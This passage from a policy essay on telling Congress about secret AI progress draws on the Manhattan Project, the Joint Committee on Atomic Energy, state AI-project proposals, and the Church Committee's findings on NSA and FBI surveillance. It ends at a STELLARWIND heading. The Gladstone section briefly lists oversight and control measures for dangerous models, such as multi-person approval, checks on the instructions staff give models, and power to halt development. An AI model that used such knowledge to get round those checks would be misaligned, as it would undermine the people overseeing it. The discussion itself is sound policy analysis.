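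Patterson also suggested that the congressional leaders pick two senators and two representatives, all exceptionally discreet, to tour the two main sites. Engel eventually visited the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee with a few colleagues. Edmondson recalled that Roosevelt approved the trip and that Truman had to approve it again after Roosevelt's death. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money. Edmondson advised caution about Groves's account and found no record of what Engel thought.

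The War Department had a respectable case for what it did, since a speech in the House could have alerted Germany or Japan, and the leaders of both parties had agreed to the arrangement. However, the secrecy was more effective against Engel than against the Soviet Union, which was receiving design information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory. Edmondson thought that when officials went to the leaders in 1944, their private attitude was closer to needing money and having to tell someone than to respect for Congress.

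The need for money also gave Engel his influence, and this part of the history applies poorly to AI. Private investors pay for the leading AI models, so a company and an agency can keep a secret about research speed for years without asking any committee for money. An undisclosed model also doesn't bring 120,000 workers into a congressional district, where their neighbours will start asking questions.

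### A committee with a right to know

Once the bomb was public, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy. Truman backed the May–Johnson bill in October 1945, and Groves and Bush testified for it. Some leading physicists accepted it, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had misgivings, but many scientists in the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories objected. The bill met resistance in the Senate because parts of it seemed to offer a way for the army to gain control. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the two top administrators were supposed to be civilians, but the president could appoint military officers instead if he declared a security threat.

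Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut wrote the alternative, the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It gave the army's plants, laboratories and weapons work to an Atomic Energy Commission with five civilian members, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The act also went further on secrecy than ordinary classification rules. It treated information about making atomic weapons as "restricted data" from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory, and no similar rule applies to AI research.

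Along with this secrecy, the act created a permanent overseer, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party. It could hire its own experts and compel witnesses to appear. All bills that dealt mainly with atomic energy went to it, and unlike other joint committees it could send bills to the floor of both chambers. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities.

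The words "fully" and "currently" were each meant to fix a problem from the war. The seven leaders of 1944 had known what the bomb was, but the War Department chose what else to tell them. Under a duty to inform the committee "fully," the agency no longer had that choice. Truman learned about the bomb after most of the decisions about building it had been made. "Currently" meant that the committee should hear of things while it could still influence them. Because the duty rested on the agency, the committee did not have to know which question to ask, an obstacle Engel could never have overcome on his own. Congress strengthened the rule in 1954 by placing the same duty on the Defense Department for its atomic work, and by requiring the executive to submit planned agreements on atomic cooperation with other countries to the committee and wait thirty days. Decades later, legislators used the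 phrase again to define the president's duty to the intelligence committees.

The hydrogen bomb was an early test of the arrangement. In the autumn of 1949 the commission and its scientific advisers argued in secret over whether to build a weapon far more powerful than the one used on Hiroshima. The congressional committee knew about the dispute, and McMahon, by then its chairman, pressed Truman to go ahead. The public first heard of it on 1 November, when a member of the committee, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, mentioned the weapon during a television discussion about secrecy. Truman announced his decision to proceed the following January. Supporters of telling Congress about AI can point out that legislators were informed in time to influence the outcome, as they had not been in 1945, while opponents can point to Johnson's leak.

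The committee sometimes used its access for the public's benefit. In 1957 it held open hearings on radioactive fallout from weapons tests, where reporters heard scientists disagree about the danger. But for most of its existence it advocated atomic energy. It wanted more weapons, more reactors and a larger nuclear navy, and often criticised the commission for moving too slowly. Many of its members came from states with large atomic installations, such as New Mexico and Washington, so they had local reasons to want the programme to grow.

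Critics thought the committee and the commission had become partners. Harold Green, a lawyer who had worked for the commission, and Alan Rosenthal, a political scientist, argued in 1963 that the committee had taken on so much of the executive's role that the usual separation between the branches had largely disappeared in this field. Secrecy made this hard to correct, because other members of Congress had not seen the committee's information and could not easily challenge its judgement. Many deferred to it for that reason.

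The arrangement broke down when reactor safety became a public controversy. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and by the early 1970s critics believed it neglected regulation, with the committee's support. Congress split the commission in 1974, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee and divided its work among several ordinary committees.

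The Joint Committee knew far more than Engel ever did, and over three decades it had a real influence on policy, so this history does not show that small informed committees always fail. But it suggests that members who receive secret briefings for years tend to adopt the outlook of the agency that briefs them, particularly if their constituents gain from its growth. An AI committee whose members represented the districts with the largest data centres would face a similar temptation.

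### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the American government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He expected the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a group of democracies to join.

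He gave two main reasons. The first was that a start-up cannot defend itself against a hostile state's spies, so private development would in effect hand the technology to China. The second was that a technology this powerful needs a "sane chain of command", which a company's chief executive cannot provide.

In that forecast, Congress's main job is to fund the project. Funding could give Congress more control than it did in 1944, because nobody could hide trillions of dollars under a heading like "Expediting Production", and members would have to debate the project openly before they voted. But approving a project is different from overseeing it. A chain of command limits what a general or a contractor may do, but because it ends with the president, it gives little protection against misuse by him or by people acting on his orders.

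Aschenbrenner had compared AI secrets to the plans for submarines and bombers, but *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* pointed out that private firms make much of what goes into those weapons and that large parts of the supply chain are open. The government already knows how to lock down the military uses of a technology without taking over a whole industry. The case for a single state project is weak if AI resembles a utility that everyone can buy, and much stronger if it is one all-powerful system.

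*Against Aschenbrenner* objected to the essay's claim to be merely describing the future. It drew on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who blamed the failure of twentieth-century governments to remove threats to human survival on the habit of treating those threats as contests between nations. On this view, telling officials that a race for superintelligence is inevitable makes them more likely to start one. The objection also bears on disclosure, because officials who see AI mainly as a weapon will tend to classify what they learn about it.

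*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questioned the forecast that human-level AI could arrive by 2027. METR's estimate that one company's pace of progress has doubled seems to weaken that criticism, though faster progress in 2026 does not guarantee human-level AI in 2027.

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have fared badly so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked his predictions in May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. But the companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars in spending, and no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed. The government had loosened export controls on chips, while Aschenbrenner wanted them tightened. Some of his deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, so some of these forecasts could still come true.

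### The commission's recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 as an advisory body, and congressional leaders of both parties appoint its twelve members. In its November 2024 annual report, the commission's first recommendation was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence. The commission also asked Congress to let the executive sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the Pentagon give the programme its highest priority rating, so that its orders would go ahead of others in suppliers' queues.

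Unlike the original, this proposal calls for the whole legislature to decide in public whether the project should exist. The recommendation contains almost nothing about what happens afterwards, with no rules for reporting to Congress, no limits on who may use the resulting system and no conditions under which work should stop. Multi-year contracts would also reduce how often officials had to return to answer questions.

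The commission cited China's ambitions to justify the race, and sceptics replied that it had offered little evidence of a comparable Chinese programme to build general intelligence. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a different argument with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected that if the United States tried to build a decisive weapon, a rival state would sabotage the project or attack its data centres. Congress has not created the proposed programme.

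### Gladstone AI's plan

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, examined much more closely who would control the result. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security. They spent a year on the study, interviewed more than 100 specialists and visited data centres with former special forces soldiers. They published it in April 2025 with some passages blacked out.

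Harris and Harris believed that the executive itself knew too little, which is the opposite problem to executive-only disclosure. One former researcher told them that the government did not really know what was going on in the companies. Technical staff and officials complained to them that the companies' policy teams filtered what officials heard. Harris and Harris also thought that China might know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington did, because American intelligence agencies cannot lawfully spy on American companies and Chinese agencies face no such limit. They reported that a former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, thought legislators would have an appetite to "shut this all down" if they knew how badly foreign spies might have compromised one company. By that he meant moving the most dangerous research out of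 such companies. If he was right, withholding information from Congress was already affecting policy in 2025.

Their chapter on the chain of command is the most detailed treatment of oversight in any of the three proposals. A political appointee on a four-year term, they warned, could end up with more power than any leader in history without anyone having intended it. Control might shrink to a handful of people, or even one. They wanted restraints in place from the start, and took the nuclear chain of command as a guide, while admitting that nobody has experience in designing oversight for such a project. Among their suggestions and open questions were:

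- how many people should have to approve a major decision independently, and which decisions count as major;
- how to check the instructions that staff give to the most dangerous models, and whether anyone should use a highly persuasive model alone;
- direct and constant contact between the overseers and the researchers, with protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems;
- power to halt development after a serious security breach, or if control of the system looks too difficult or oversight is close to failing.

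They saw a conflict between these checks and the need for speed and secrecy, and did not claim to have resolved it. They wanted the project to answer ultimately to elected representatives, but left the question of how to do this to its designers. Almost every specific check they described operates inside the project or the executive branch.

Harris and Harris's funding plans would work against their plans for accountability. They expected large technology companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and doubted that the government could pay for everything. Private investors would therefore fund most of the work and take a share of the returns, while the government paid for security, control research and oversight. Congress would have to approve major government funding, but Harris and Harris preferred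 "no-year" money, which an agency can keep spending after the fiscal year ends. They acknowledged that Congress gives up some of its power when it grants such funds. During the atomic bomb project, the need to request money each year had forced Patterson to go to Taber's office.

Harris and Harris did not think a project of this size could be as secret as the Manhattan Project. Everyone they asked agreed that China would notice its energy use. They argued that a public commitment to democratic oversight would win allies whom a Chinese project could not attract. But they also listed freedom-of-information requests among the ways sensitive details of a data centre could be exposed. Outsiders would probably know that the project existed but not how fast its research was going.

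Many of the plan's most alarming claims come from unnamed people inside companies and agencies, and readers cannot check some of its argument because passages are blacked out. The plan also relies on efforts to delay China's progress, including offensive operations. Harris and Harris accepted that this could lead to escalation but thought the present course was also dangerous. Hendrycks and his co-writers would expect those operations to provoke the sabotage they feared.

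They wanted the Energy Department to supervise the project, mostly on security and control, and private companies to do the technical work, because few of the officials and specialists they consulted thought the government could run it day to day. The government has not launched any such project.

### Whether Congress would have to agree

All three proposals assume that Congress would vote money at some point, but a president might be able to begin without a vote. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considered how the executive could take direct control of all general AI development, and pointed to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the president can compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and can control the distribution of materials and services. If the government used those powers to claim all the computing power needed for the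 largest training runs, it would in effect forbid such runs anywhere else, though the companies would formally remain private.

The legal argument is untested. Congress must periodically renew most of the act, which gives members a chance to attach reporting requirements. The government had not used the act to set up such a project when Dubach checked in May 2026, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had raised the possibility of invoking it during a contract dispute with Anthropic earlier that year.

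The closest official parallel to the wartime project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order describes the mission as comparable to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". It directs the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials. It does not merge the AI companies, aim at superintelligence or take over unreleased models. The order was public from the day he signed it, and it requires the energy secretary to report on progress to the president every year.

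## Political misuse of secret intelligence found by the Church Committee

During the Second World War the executive hid the atomic bomb from Congress but did not use that secret against Americans at home. The security agencies did use other secret powers against Americans, before the war and for three decades after it. They read citizens' telegrams and letters, tried to wreck the careers and marriages of people whose politics they disliked, and gave political information to every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon. Much of the evidence comes from the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of 1975 and 1976. This record is the best historical test of the last step in the argument against executive-only disclosure, in which officials use what they secretly hold against domestic rivals.

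### How the inquiry began

In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on antiwar protesters inside the United States. Nixon had resigned over Watergate four months earlier, and few members of Congress trusted the executive branch. The Senate set up an investigating committee on 27 January 1975, and the House followed on 19 February. According to a CIA history, the agency's officials had never before faced hostile congressional committees.

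The Church Committee, a Senate committee of six Democrats and five Republicans, took its name from its chairman, Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. It could subpoena documents and question witnesses under oath. It read National Security Council records and took sworn testimony from officials as senior as the serving secretary of state. The Senate's instructions covered illegal mail opening, gaps in the laws that protect citizens, and the need for stronger oversight by Congress. Senators also wanted to know whether the NSA needed a law to govern it. It had none, because President Truman had created it in 1952 with a Top Secret directive.

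While the Church Committee was at work, a commission appointed by President Ford and led by Vice President Nelson Rockefeller was also examining the CIA. In June 1975 the commission reported that when the CIA monitored telephone calls to Latin America for drug traffickers, its officials had told staff not to gather information on Americans. The Church Committee then obtained a CIA memorandum from November 1972 that contradicted this. The NSA had given CIA operators the names and telephone numbers of Americans because it thought these details too sensitive for the young military staff at its own listening post. The committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* describes the episode and is also the main source on the two NSA programmes that matter most here.

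### SHAMROCK and the telegraph companies

During the war, censors could read every international message that passed through the United States. In August 1945, as Japan was surrendering, the Army wanted to keep copying foreign governments' telegrams, so it sent two representatives to New York to ask the three companies that carried most of them to allow it.

An official at ITT refused outright. A vice president of Western Union agreed to help unless the attorney general ruled it illegal. Army representatives then returned to ITT on 21 August and suggested to a vice president that ITT would not want to be the only company that did not cooperate. ITT's president gave in that day, on the same condition as Western Union, and RCA's president was also willing to help.

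According to the Army's report of the trip, the executives feared that the scheme was illegal, since the Communications Act of 1934 forbade carriers to disclose the messages they handled, and that the communications workers' union would find out and expose them. Their lawyers all advised them not to take part, but they were willing to do so if the attorney general promised to protect them. The Church Committee found no proof that he made that promise, but all three companies were cooperating by early October.

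In 1947 the companies asked for assurances again, this time from the president as well. James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, met ITT and RCA on 16 December and told them on Truman's behalf that their help was essential and that they would not be prosecuted, but that he could not bind his successors. His successor, Louis Johnson, repeated the promise in 1949, and there is no sign that the companies asked for it again. The programme relied on these assurances for another 26 years, long after the officials who gave them had left office.

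At first, military staff and company employees sorted paper tapes by hand and put the useful messages on microfilm. In the early 1960s RCA began to store its traffic on magnetic tape, and ITT followed. By 1964 an NSA computer could search RCA's tapes for any name or word the agency chose. This let the agency pick out individual Americans' telegrams under an arrangement for reading embassies' cables, without negotiating a new agreement. In the programme's last two or three years, NSA analysts read about 150,000 telegrams a month.

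The NSA never told the companies that it was reading Americans' messages, and they never asked. In 1945 only two or three people at each company knew of the arrangement. Later managers inherited it and assumed someone had checked it. In 1968 a vice president of Western Union International, which had taken over Western Union's overseas business, found a microfilm machine in the transmission room. An NSA courier told the company he was from the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. It continued until 1972, when other officials at the company rediscovered it. Both sides said that no money or favours had changed hands and that the companies had acted out of patriotism.

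Secretary of Defence James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975. The NSA said the telegrams had lost their value as intelligence and the risk of exposure had grown.

### The NSA's watch lists

A watch list is a list of names and phrases that analysts use to select messages from those they intercept. Most of the names on the NSA's lists belonged to foreigners, but in the early 1960s the FBI began to submit the names of Americans who had dealings with Cuba, and the Secret Service used the lists to look for threats to the president.

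On 20 October 1967 General William Yarborough, the head of Army intelligence, asked the NSA for anything it had on foreign control of American "peace" and "Black Power" groups. A senior NSA official testified that he had never seen such a request before. Over the next six years the NSA's watch lists came to include about 1,200 Americans, among them members of radical groups, celebrities and ordinary protesters. The FBI supplied about 950 of the names.

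The NSA gave the programme a charter and the codename MINARET in July 1969. The charter covered foreign influence on protest, but also Americans whose own activities might lead to civil disturbances. Staff left the NSA's name off the reports, gave them no serial numbers and kept them out of the ordinary files, precautions the agency did not take even for its most sensitive foreign intelligence. Because most of the messages were personal and harmless, the Church Committee attributed this secrecy to the targets being Americans. One intercepted message mentioned a senator's wife. Others concerned a peace concert or contained a reporter's dispatch from Southeast Asia to his magazine in New York.

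Investigators found no evidence of significant foreign support for the protesters. An FBI official testified that the lists had produced very little of use. General Lew Allen, who became the NSA's director in August 1973, was more positive and told the senators that a major terrorist act in the United States had been prevented. But he conceded that the extreme secrecy had made the reports much less valuable, because so few officials could see them.

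The courts did more than Congress to end the lists, though they never ruled on them. In June 1972 the Supreme Court held that the president could not wiretap domestic groups without a warrant, even in the name of national security. The next year a criminal case risked exposing the NSA's methods, so the government dropped the prosecution. The Justice Department's criminal division, which had not known about the lists, then told Attorney General Elliot Richardson, and on 1 October 1973 he asked the NSA to stop supplying the FBI and the Secret Service. The committee concluded that at least two of his predecessors and two defence secretaries had been generally aware that the NSA was monitoring Americans' communications, and that none of them had stopped it. Even after 1973, no statute prevented a president from restarting the monitoring.

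### COINTELPRO and the campaign against Martin Luther King

Besides collecting information, the FBI ran COINTELPRO, short for counterintelligence program, from 1956 to 1971 to disrupt groups and "neutralize" individuals it considered threats. It first targeted the Communist Party and later added the Ku Klux Klan, black organisations and the student left. FBI leaders turned to these methods partly because they thought the law and the courts gave them too little power over dissidents.

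The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) lists tactics such as sending anonymous letters to employers to get people fired and to spouses to break up marriages. Agents falsely labelled members of violent groups as informers, which exposed them to attack. They wrote to tell the leader of a Chicago street gang that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, hoping he would retaliate. They also obtained a protest leader's tax returns and tried to provoke an audit that would keep him away from the Democratic convention.

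The FBI targeted Martin Luther King Jr. from late 1963 until his death in 1968. After his "I have a dream" speech, its domestic intelligence division called him the "most dangerous and effective Negro leader in the country". Within months the Bureau decided to destroy his influence and promote a replacement it chose. It hid microphones in his hotel rooms and worked to discredit him with churches, universities, the press, members of Congress and foreign heads of state. In 1964 it sent him a tape from the microphones with an anonymous note. He and his advisers read the note as a threat to release the recording unless he killed himself. By 1968 officials were justifying the campaign by saying that King might one day give up non-violence.

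The evidence for all this is unusually strong because the FBI wrote down its plans and the senators quoted them. The effects are harder to establish. One field office claimed that its letter had "contributed very strongly" to the end of a marriage, but field offices had an interest in reporting success to headquarters. The committee also acknowledged that the cause of a target's misfortunes was sometimes difficult to prove.

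### Mail opening, CHAOS and the scale of collection

The CIA opened mail for about twenty years while knowing that this was illegal. One letter it intercepted was addressed to Nixon when he was a candidate in 1968. In 1970 the heads of the CIA and the FBI signed a document for Nixon that correctly called mail opening illegal, falsely said it had stopped, and proposed to resume it. Nixon agreed and then withdrew his approval five days later, but the CIA kept opening letters.

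Operation CHAOS was the CIA's search for foreign influence on American protest movements. The agency's founding law denied it police powers and any internal security role, so officials described the work as foreign intelligence. The NSA described its watch lists in much the same way.

The Church Committee gave these figures for the main collection programmes:

| Agency | Activity | Years | Scale |
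|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Opened and photographed letters | 1953–1973 | Nearly 250,000 letters; an index of nearly 1.5 million names |
| FBI | Opened and photographed letters in eight cities | 1940–1966 | At least 130,000 letters |
| CIA | Operation CHAOS | 1967–1973 | 300,000 people in a computer index; files on about 7,200 Americans and more than 100 groups |
| Army | Kept files on civilians | Mid-1960s–1971 | An estimated 100,000 Americans |
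| Internal Revenue Service | Kept intelligence files, and began some tax investigations for political reasons | 1969–1973 | More than 11,000 people and groups |
| FBI | Kept domestic intelligence files | To 1975 | More than 500,000 files at headquarters |

The rows overlap, so their sum is not the total number of victims. Some of the inquiry's counts are certainly too low, because the NSA had destroyed its watch-list material from before the autumn of 1969 and all its records on drug trafficking, which involved a separate list of 450 Americans.

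### What presidents asked for

Much of this surveillance began with a security purpose, even if a stretched one. The Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* separately covers requests that served a president's own political interests. These were usually for a "name check", a search of everything the FBI already had on a person. Agents did not verify what they found, so they could pass old rumours to the White House.

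The Church Committee found that administrations of both parties had misused secret intelligence for political purposes. Roosevelt, a Democrat, had the FBI file the names of people who sent telegrams criticising his defence policy. Truman received inside information on unions' negotiating plans and journalists' publishing plans. Eisenhower, a Republican, received reports on the social contacts of Eleanor Roosevelt and a Supreme Court justice. Under Kennedy, the FBI tapped the phones of a congressional aide, lobbyists and a Washington law firm during an investigation of foreign lobbying over sugar quotas.

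The abuse seems to have grown under Johnson and Nixon. In the closing days of the 1964 campaign, Johnson's aide Bill Moyers asked the FBI for name checks on everyone who worked in the Senate office of Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater. The FBI reported on two of them.

That August, Democrats had met in Atlantic City to nominate Johnson. The Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party, a mostly black group, was challenging the right of the state's all-white delegation to its seats, and Johnson feared that a televised fight would lose him votes in the South. The FBI sent a squad of agents, officially to warn of disorder. It kept King's hotel room and an office used by civil rights organisers under electronic surveillance. The Church Committee found that Johnson received extensive reports from this surveillance on political activity at the convention, which included his own party's internal negotiations.

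Johnson's staff also asked about senators who opposed the Vietnam War. In 1966 the FBI compared senators' statements with the Communist Party line. The next year it searched its files on seven senators who had criticised the bombing of North Vietnam. Marvin Watson, the aide who passed on many of these requests, told the Bureau to send its replies to a more junior official, so that no one who saw them would suspect that he or the president had asked.

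The surveillance during the 1968 election is harder to judge. Johnson suspected that South Vietnam was sabotaging peace talks to help Nixon, possibly through Anna Chennault, a prominent Republican. Notes by a Nixon aide that became public in 2017 suggest that Johnson had good reason. The FBI followed Chennault but did not tap her telephone, because exposure would have embarrassed the Bureau. With the attorney general's approval, it eavesdropped on South Vietnamese officials. Johnson also demanded the telephone records of Spiro Agnew, Nixon's running mate. When Cartha DeLoach, a senior FBI official, refused to call the telephone company late at night, Johnson came on the line and reminded him that the president was commander in chief. The FBI checked the records the next day and found only calls by Agnew's staff. Johnson had both a real security concern and an electoral one, and no outsider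 was in a position to separate them.

Nixon's aides asked for name checks on a liberal campaigner and on Daniel Schorr, a CBS reporter. The administration also tapped 17 people, ostensibly to find who was leaking national secrets, but the records contain no security reason for three of the taps. Two of those three people advised on domestic affairs and had no access to foreign policy papers. The Church Committee heard that in July 1971 the FBI leaked damaging material about the lawyer of Daniel Ellsberg, who had given the Pentagon Papers to the press. The FBI sent the resulting article to the White House without revealing that it was the source.

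The committee thought the FBI pleased whoever held office to protect its own position, rather than working for either party, and many politicians feared what its files held on them. In 1971 Hale Boggs, the House majority leader, warned that fear of surveillance could compromise a politician's freedom as effectively as surveillance itself.

### Why Congress had not known

The agencies were partly to blame, because they concealed programmes or described only their least questionable parts. But the Church Committee also blamed Congress, which had funded the agencies without asking how they spent the money and had set no limits on domestic intelligence. Some members of Congress knew of improper activities and did not object, and others pushed the agencies to do more.

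The executive branch began the FBI's domestic intelligence work on its own in 1936. According to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), Congress made no substantial inquiry into it for almost forty years. The small armed services and appropriations subcommittees that oversaw the CIA rarely met. Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who served on them, said in 1956 that the CIA was not reluctant to talk, but that he would rather not know some of what it could tell him. Loch Johnson, who had worked for Church on the committee's inquiry, treated the whole Cold War period as a failure by lawmakers to hold the agencies to account in *Congressional Supervision of America's Secret Agencies* (2004).

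Two legislators learned about SHAMROCK in 1948. Forrestal's office wanted to amend the Communications Act to make the companies' cooperation legal, and officials told the chairmen of the two judiciary committees in confidence why the change was necessary. The Senate committee approved the amendment in a closed session on 16 June, though not unanimously, and left its chairman to decide whether to send the bill to the full Senate. Forrestal's representative then told the chairman that the department did not want the matter discussed on the Senate floor, and the bill went no further. One Defense Department official thought the effort had still given the administration enough support to continue its arrangement with the companies.

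The executive asked Congress for legal authority, backed away when that would have meant a public debate, and went ahead without the authority. Confidential notice to two chairmen gave the executive political cover but did not stop the programme.

Even with subpoena power, the Church Committee had difficulty learning about the NSA's telegram programme in 1975. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Britt Snider, one of two committee staff members assigned to investigate the NSA, recalled that in June the agency would not confirm the programme had existed. In July it offered to tell only Church and John Tower, the committee's senior Republican. It gave a detailed briefing in September, after newspapers had published parts of the story, and assured the committee that it had searched all its files.

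When Church described SHAMROCK in public on 6 November, the Church Committee (1975) believed that the government's only documents on it concerned the meetings of 1947 and 1949. The following March, the NSA produced a file of records from the 1945 negotiations, which one of its lower-level employees had been holding. The papers on the 1948 bill arrived from the National Archives in late April, when the final report was already at the printer. The committee had a bipartisan mandate, a large staff and the power to compel testimony, yet it nearly published without learning that Congress had once been told.

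### What secrecy did to the agencies

Secret intelligence programmes grew because nobody outside them could object. Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide who had coordinated a plan for more illegal surveillance in 1970, warned the Church Committee that surveillance could gradually move from "the kid with a bomb" to people with picket signs, and then to people with the other candidate's bumper sticker. The committee found this tendency to expand in every programme it examined.

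Officials also stopped asking whether their actions were lawful. The head of the FBI's intelligence division for ten years testified that he had never heard anyone, himself included, raise the question. CIA officials knew that opening mail was illegal but worried about its "flap potential", the trouble that exposure would cause. Many of the programmes ended only when Congress or the press exposed them or threatened to.

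Secrecy also distorted what presidents learned. An FBI division at first judged that Communist efforts to influence the civil rights movement had been an "obvious failure". The facts did not change much, but J. Edgar Hoover, the Bureau's director, was soon telling Congress that Communist influence was vitally important. Reports on antiwar protests also emphasised Communist involvement, matching a view Johnson had already expressed. Because no independent reader could challenge the analysis, the agency could drift towards telling its superiors what they wanted to hear.

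The Church Committee also found that intelligence agencies' secret use of private organisations had blurred the line between public and private action and undermined the independence that makes private bodies useful in a democracy.

### The reforms of 1976 to 1980

The two congressional inquiries led to the creation of permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) required agencies to get permission from a special court before putting Americans under surveillance for intelligence purposes. Congress also limited the FBI director, a post Hoover had held for 48 years, to a single ten-year term, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*.

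FISA responded fairly directly to SHAMROCK and MINARET. An agency that wanted to target a particular American at home now needed a judge's order. A telephone or telegraph company that helped the government was to receive a court order or a written certification, and the law protected it from lawsuits if it acted on one, so executives would no longer have to rely on a conversation with the secretary of defence. But much of what the NSA collected abroad remained outside the act, and after 2001 the executive branch bypassed the special court that issued these orders.

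The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 gave the House and Senate intelligence committees the same right to be "fully and currently informed" that the atomic energy committee had held. Agencies had to report significant planned operations, illegal activities and serious failures, and provide information the committees requested. In extraordinary circumstances, the president could limit advance notice to the Gang of Eight. The Church Committee had wanted Congress to write a charter defining the NSA's powers, and senators drafted a long bill covering all the agencies, but it failed. The much shorter Act that passed dealt mainly with reporting to Congress and added few new limits on the agencies' activities.

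### Whether the inquiry damaged intelligence work

Critics have argued since 1975 that the investigation exposed methods, frightened off partners and made intelligence officers too cautious. On 23 December 1975 gunmen in Athens murdered Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief, and officials in Washington linked the killing to the climate the investigations had created. After the attacks of September 2001, others blamed the reforms for leaving the country badly informed.

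Welch's case is weak evidence against the committee, which had not published his name. A magazine hostile to the CIA and an Athens newspaper had already named him, and he lived in a house that earlier station chiefs had used. The claim about 2001 rests partly on the barriers between intelligence officers and criminal investigators that developed around FISA. Those barriers did hamper the FBI that summer, but the commission that investigated the attacks blamed much of the problem on officials who misunderstood the rules.

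The House inquiry supports the critics better. In January 1976 the full House voted to keep the inquiry's final report secret, but Schorr, the reporter Nixon's aides had asked about, had obtained a leaked copy and had it published. Cooperation with companies probably suffered as well. Telegraph executives who had expected permanent secrecy were listed as witnesses in the House Subcommittee on Government Information and Individual Rights' *Hearing on the Interception of Non-Verbal Communications* (1976). A company that remembered this would think hard before helping an agency informally, although the reformers wanted that caution.

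The Senate committee took some care over what it disclosed. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975) reports that the committee removed material from the exhibits for its NSA hearing under criteria it had settled with the White House and the agencies. It published the SHAMROCK report over the NSA's objection, but most of what it exposed had already ended. SHAMROCK had ended almost six months before the report was published, and COINTELPRO, the watch lists and the CIA's mail opening had stopped before the senators began work.

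The Church Committee reported that the FBI conducted more than 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives between 1960 and 1974, and that prosecutors brought no cases under the main laws against planning or advocating the government's overthrow. The General Accounting Office, which audits the executive for Congress, estimated that only 1.3% of 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations in 1974 led to a conviction. The country lost little by giving up domestic spying of this kind. However, these figures do not measure any harm to spying abroad, and the people best placed to document such harm had reasons both to keep the evidence secret and to exaggerate the harm.

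In a doctoral thesis drawing on archives and interviews, Townley concluded that the Ford administration achieved none of its strategic goals in the struggle over the inquiries, while Congress won substantial reform of oversight, partly because public opinion mattered.

### SHAMROCK and a voluntary company briefing

The telegraph companies helped the government without any legal order, as an AI company does when it volunteers a briefing to the NSA. ITT agreed because it did not want to be the only company to refuse. AI companies that compete for the government's goodwill could feel the same pressure once one of them starts briefing it. In 1945 the telegraph companies' executives accepted an official's word over their lawyers' objections. A modern executive might do something similar if an official assured her that the right people in Congress would hear about it in due course. She could not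 check whether they had, and the promise would not bind the next administration.

SHAMROCK also shows how such an arrangement can change over time. After the people who made it retired, managers who had never seen the terms kept it going, and a change in storage technology greatly changed what the agency could do with the same material. The companies asked whether they would be prosecuted, but never what happened to the telegrams.

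Under SHAMROCK, telegraph companies handed over other people's private messages, which they were legally required to protect. An AI company that describes how fast its research is going discloses its own information, and it is generally free to do so. The briefing harms no customer, and a growth rate can't be used to blackmail a senator. Only a tiny circle knew that SHAMROCK existed, whereas a legislator in 2026 knows enough to ask about AI acceleration, because the order that set up the NSA's classified review of AI models is public and OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of their acceleration figures.

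The resemblance would be much closer if a company gave an agency its customers' conversations, or let the agency run an undisclosed model on messages it had intercepted. NSA analysts could read 150,000 telegrams a month, while a capable model could read every message the agency intercepted. The NSA would probably have to tell the intelligence committees about such a programme, even if the committees had never heard of the briefing that led to it.

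## Warrantless surveillance after 2001 and the briefing of eight legislators

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised an NSA surveillance programme, codenamed STELLARWIND, that bypassed the special court set up under FISA, the surveillance law of 1978. His officials briefed a handful of legislators about it. STELLARWIND is a well-documented test of whether telling a few members of Congress restrains a secret programme.

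Most of the evidence comes from two documents. The Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) drew on about 200 interviews by the internal watchdogs of five agencies. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *ST-09-0002 Working Draft* (2009) was classified Top Secret and gave many operational details that the public report left out. It became public when the Guardian published a leaked copy in June 2013.

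### What the NSA collected, and on whose authority

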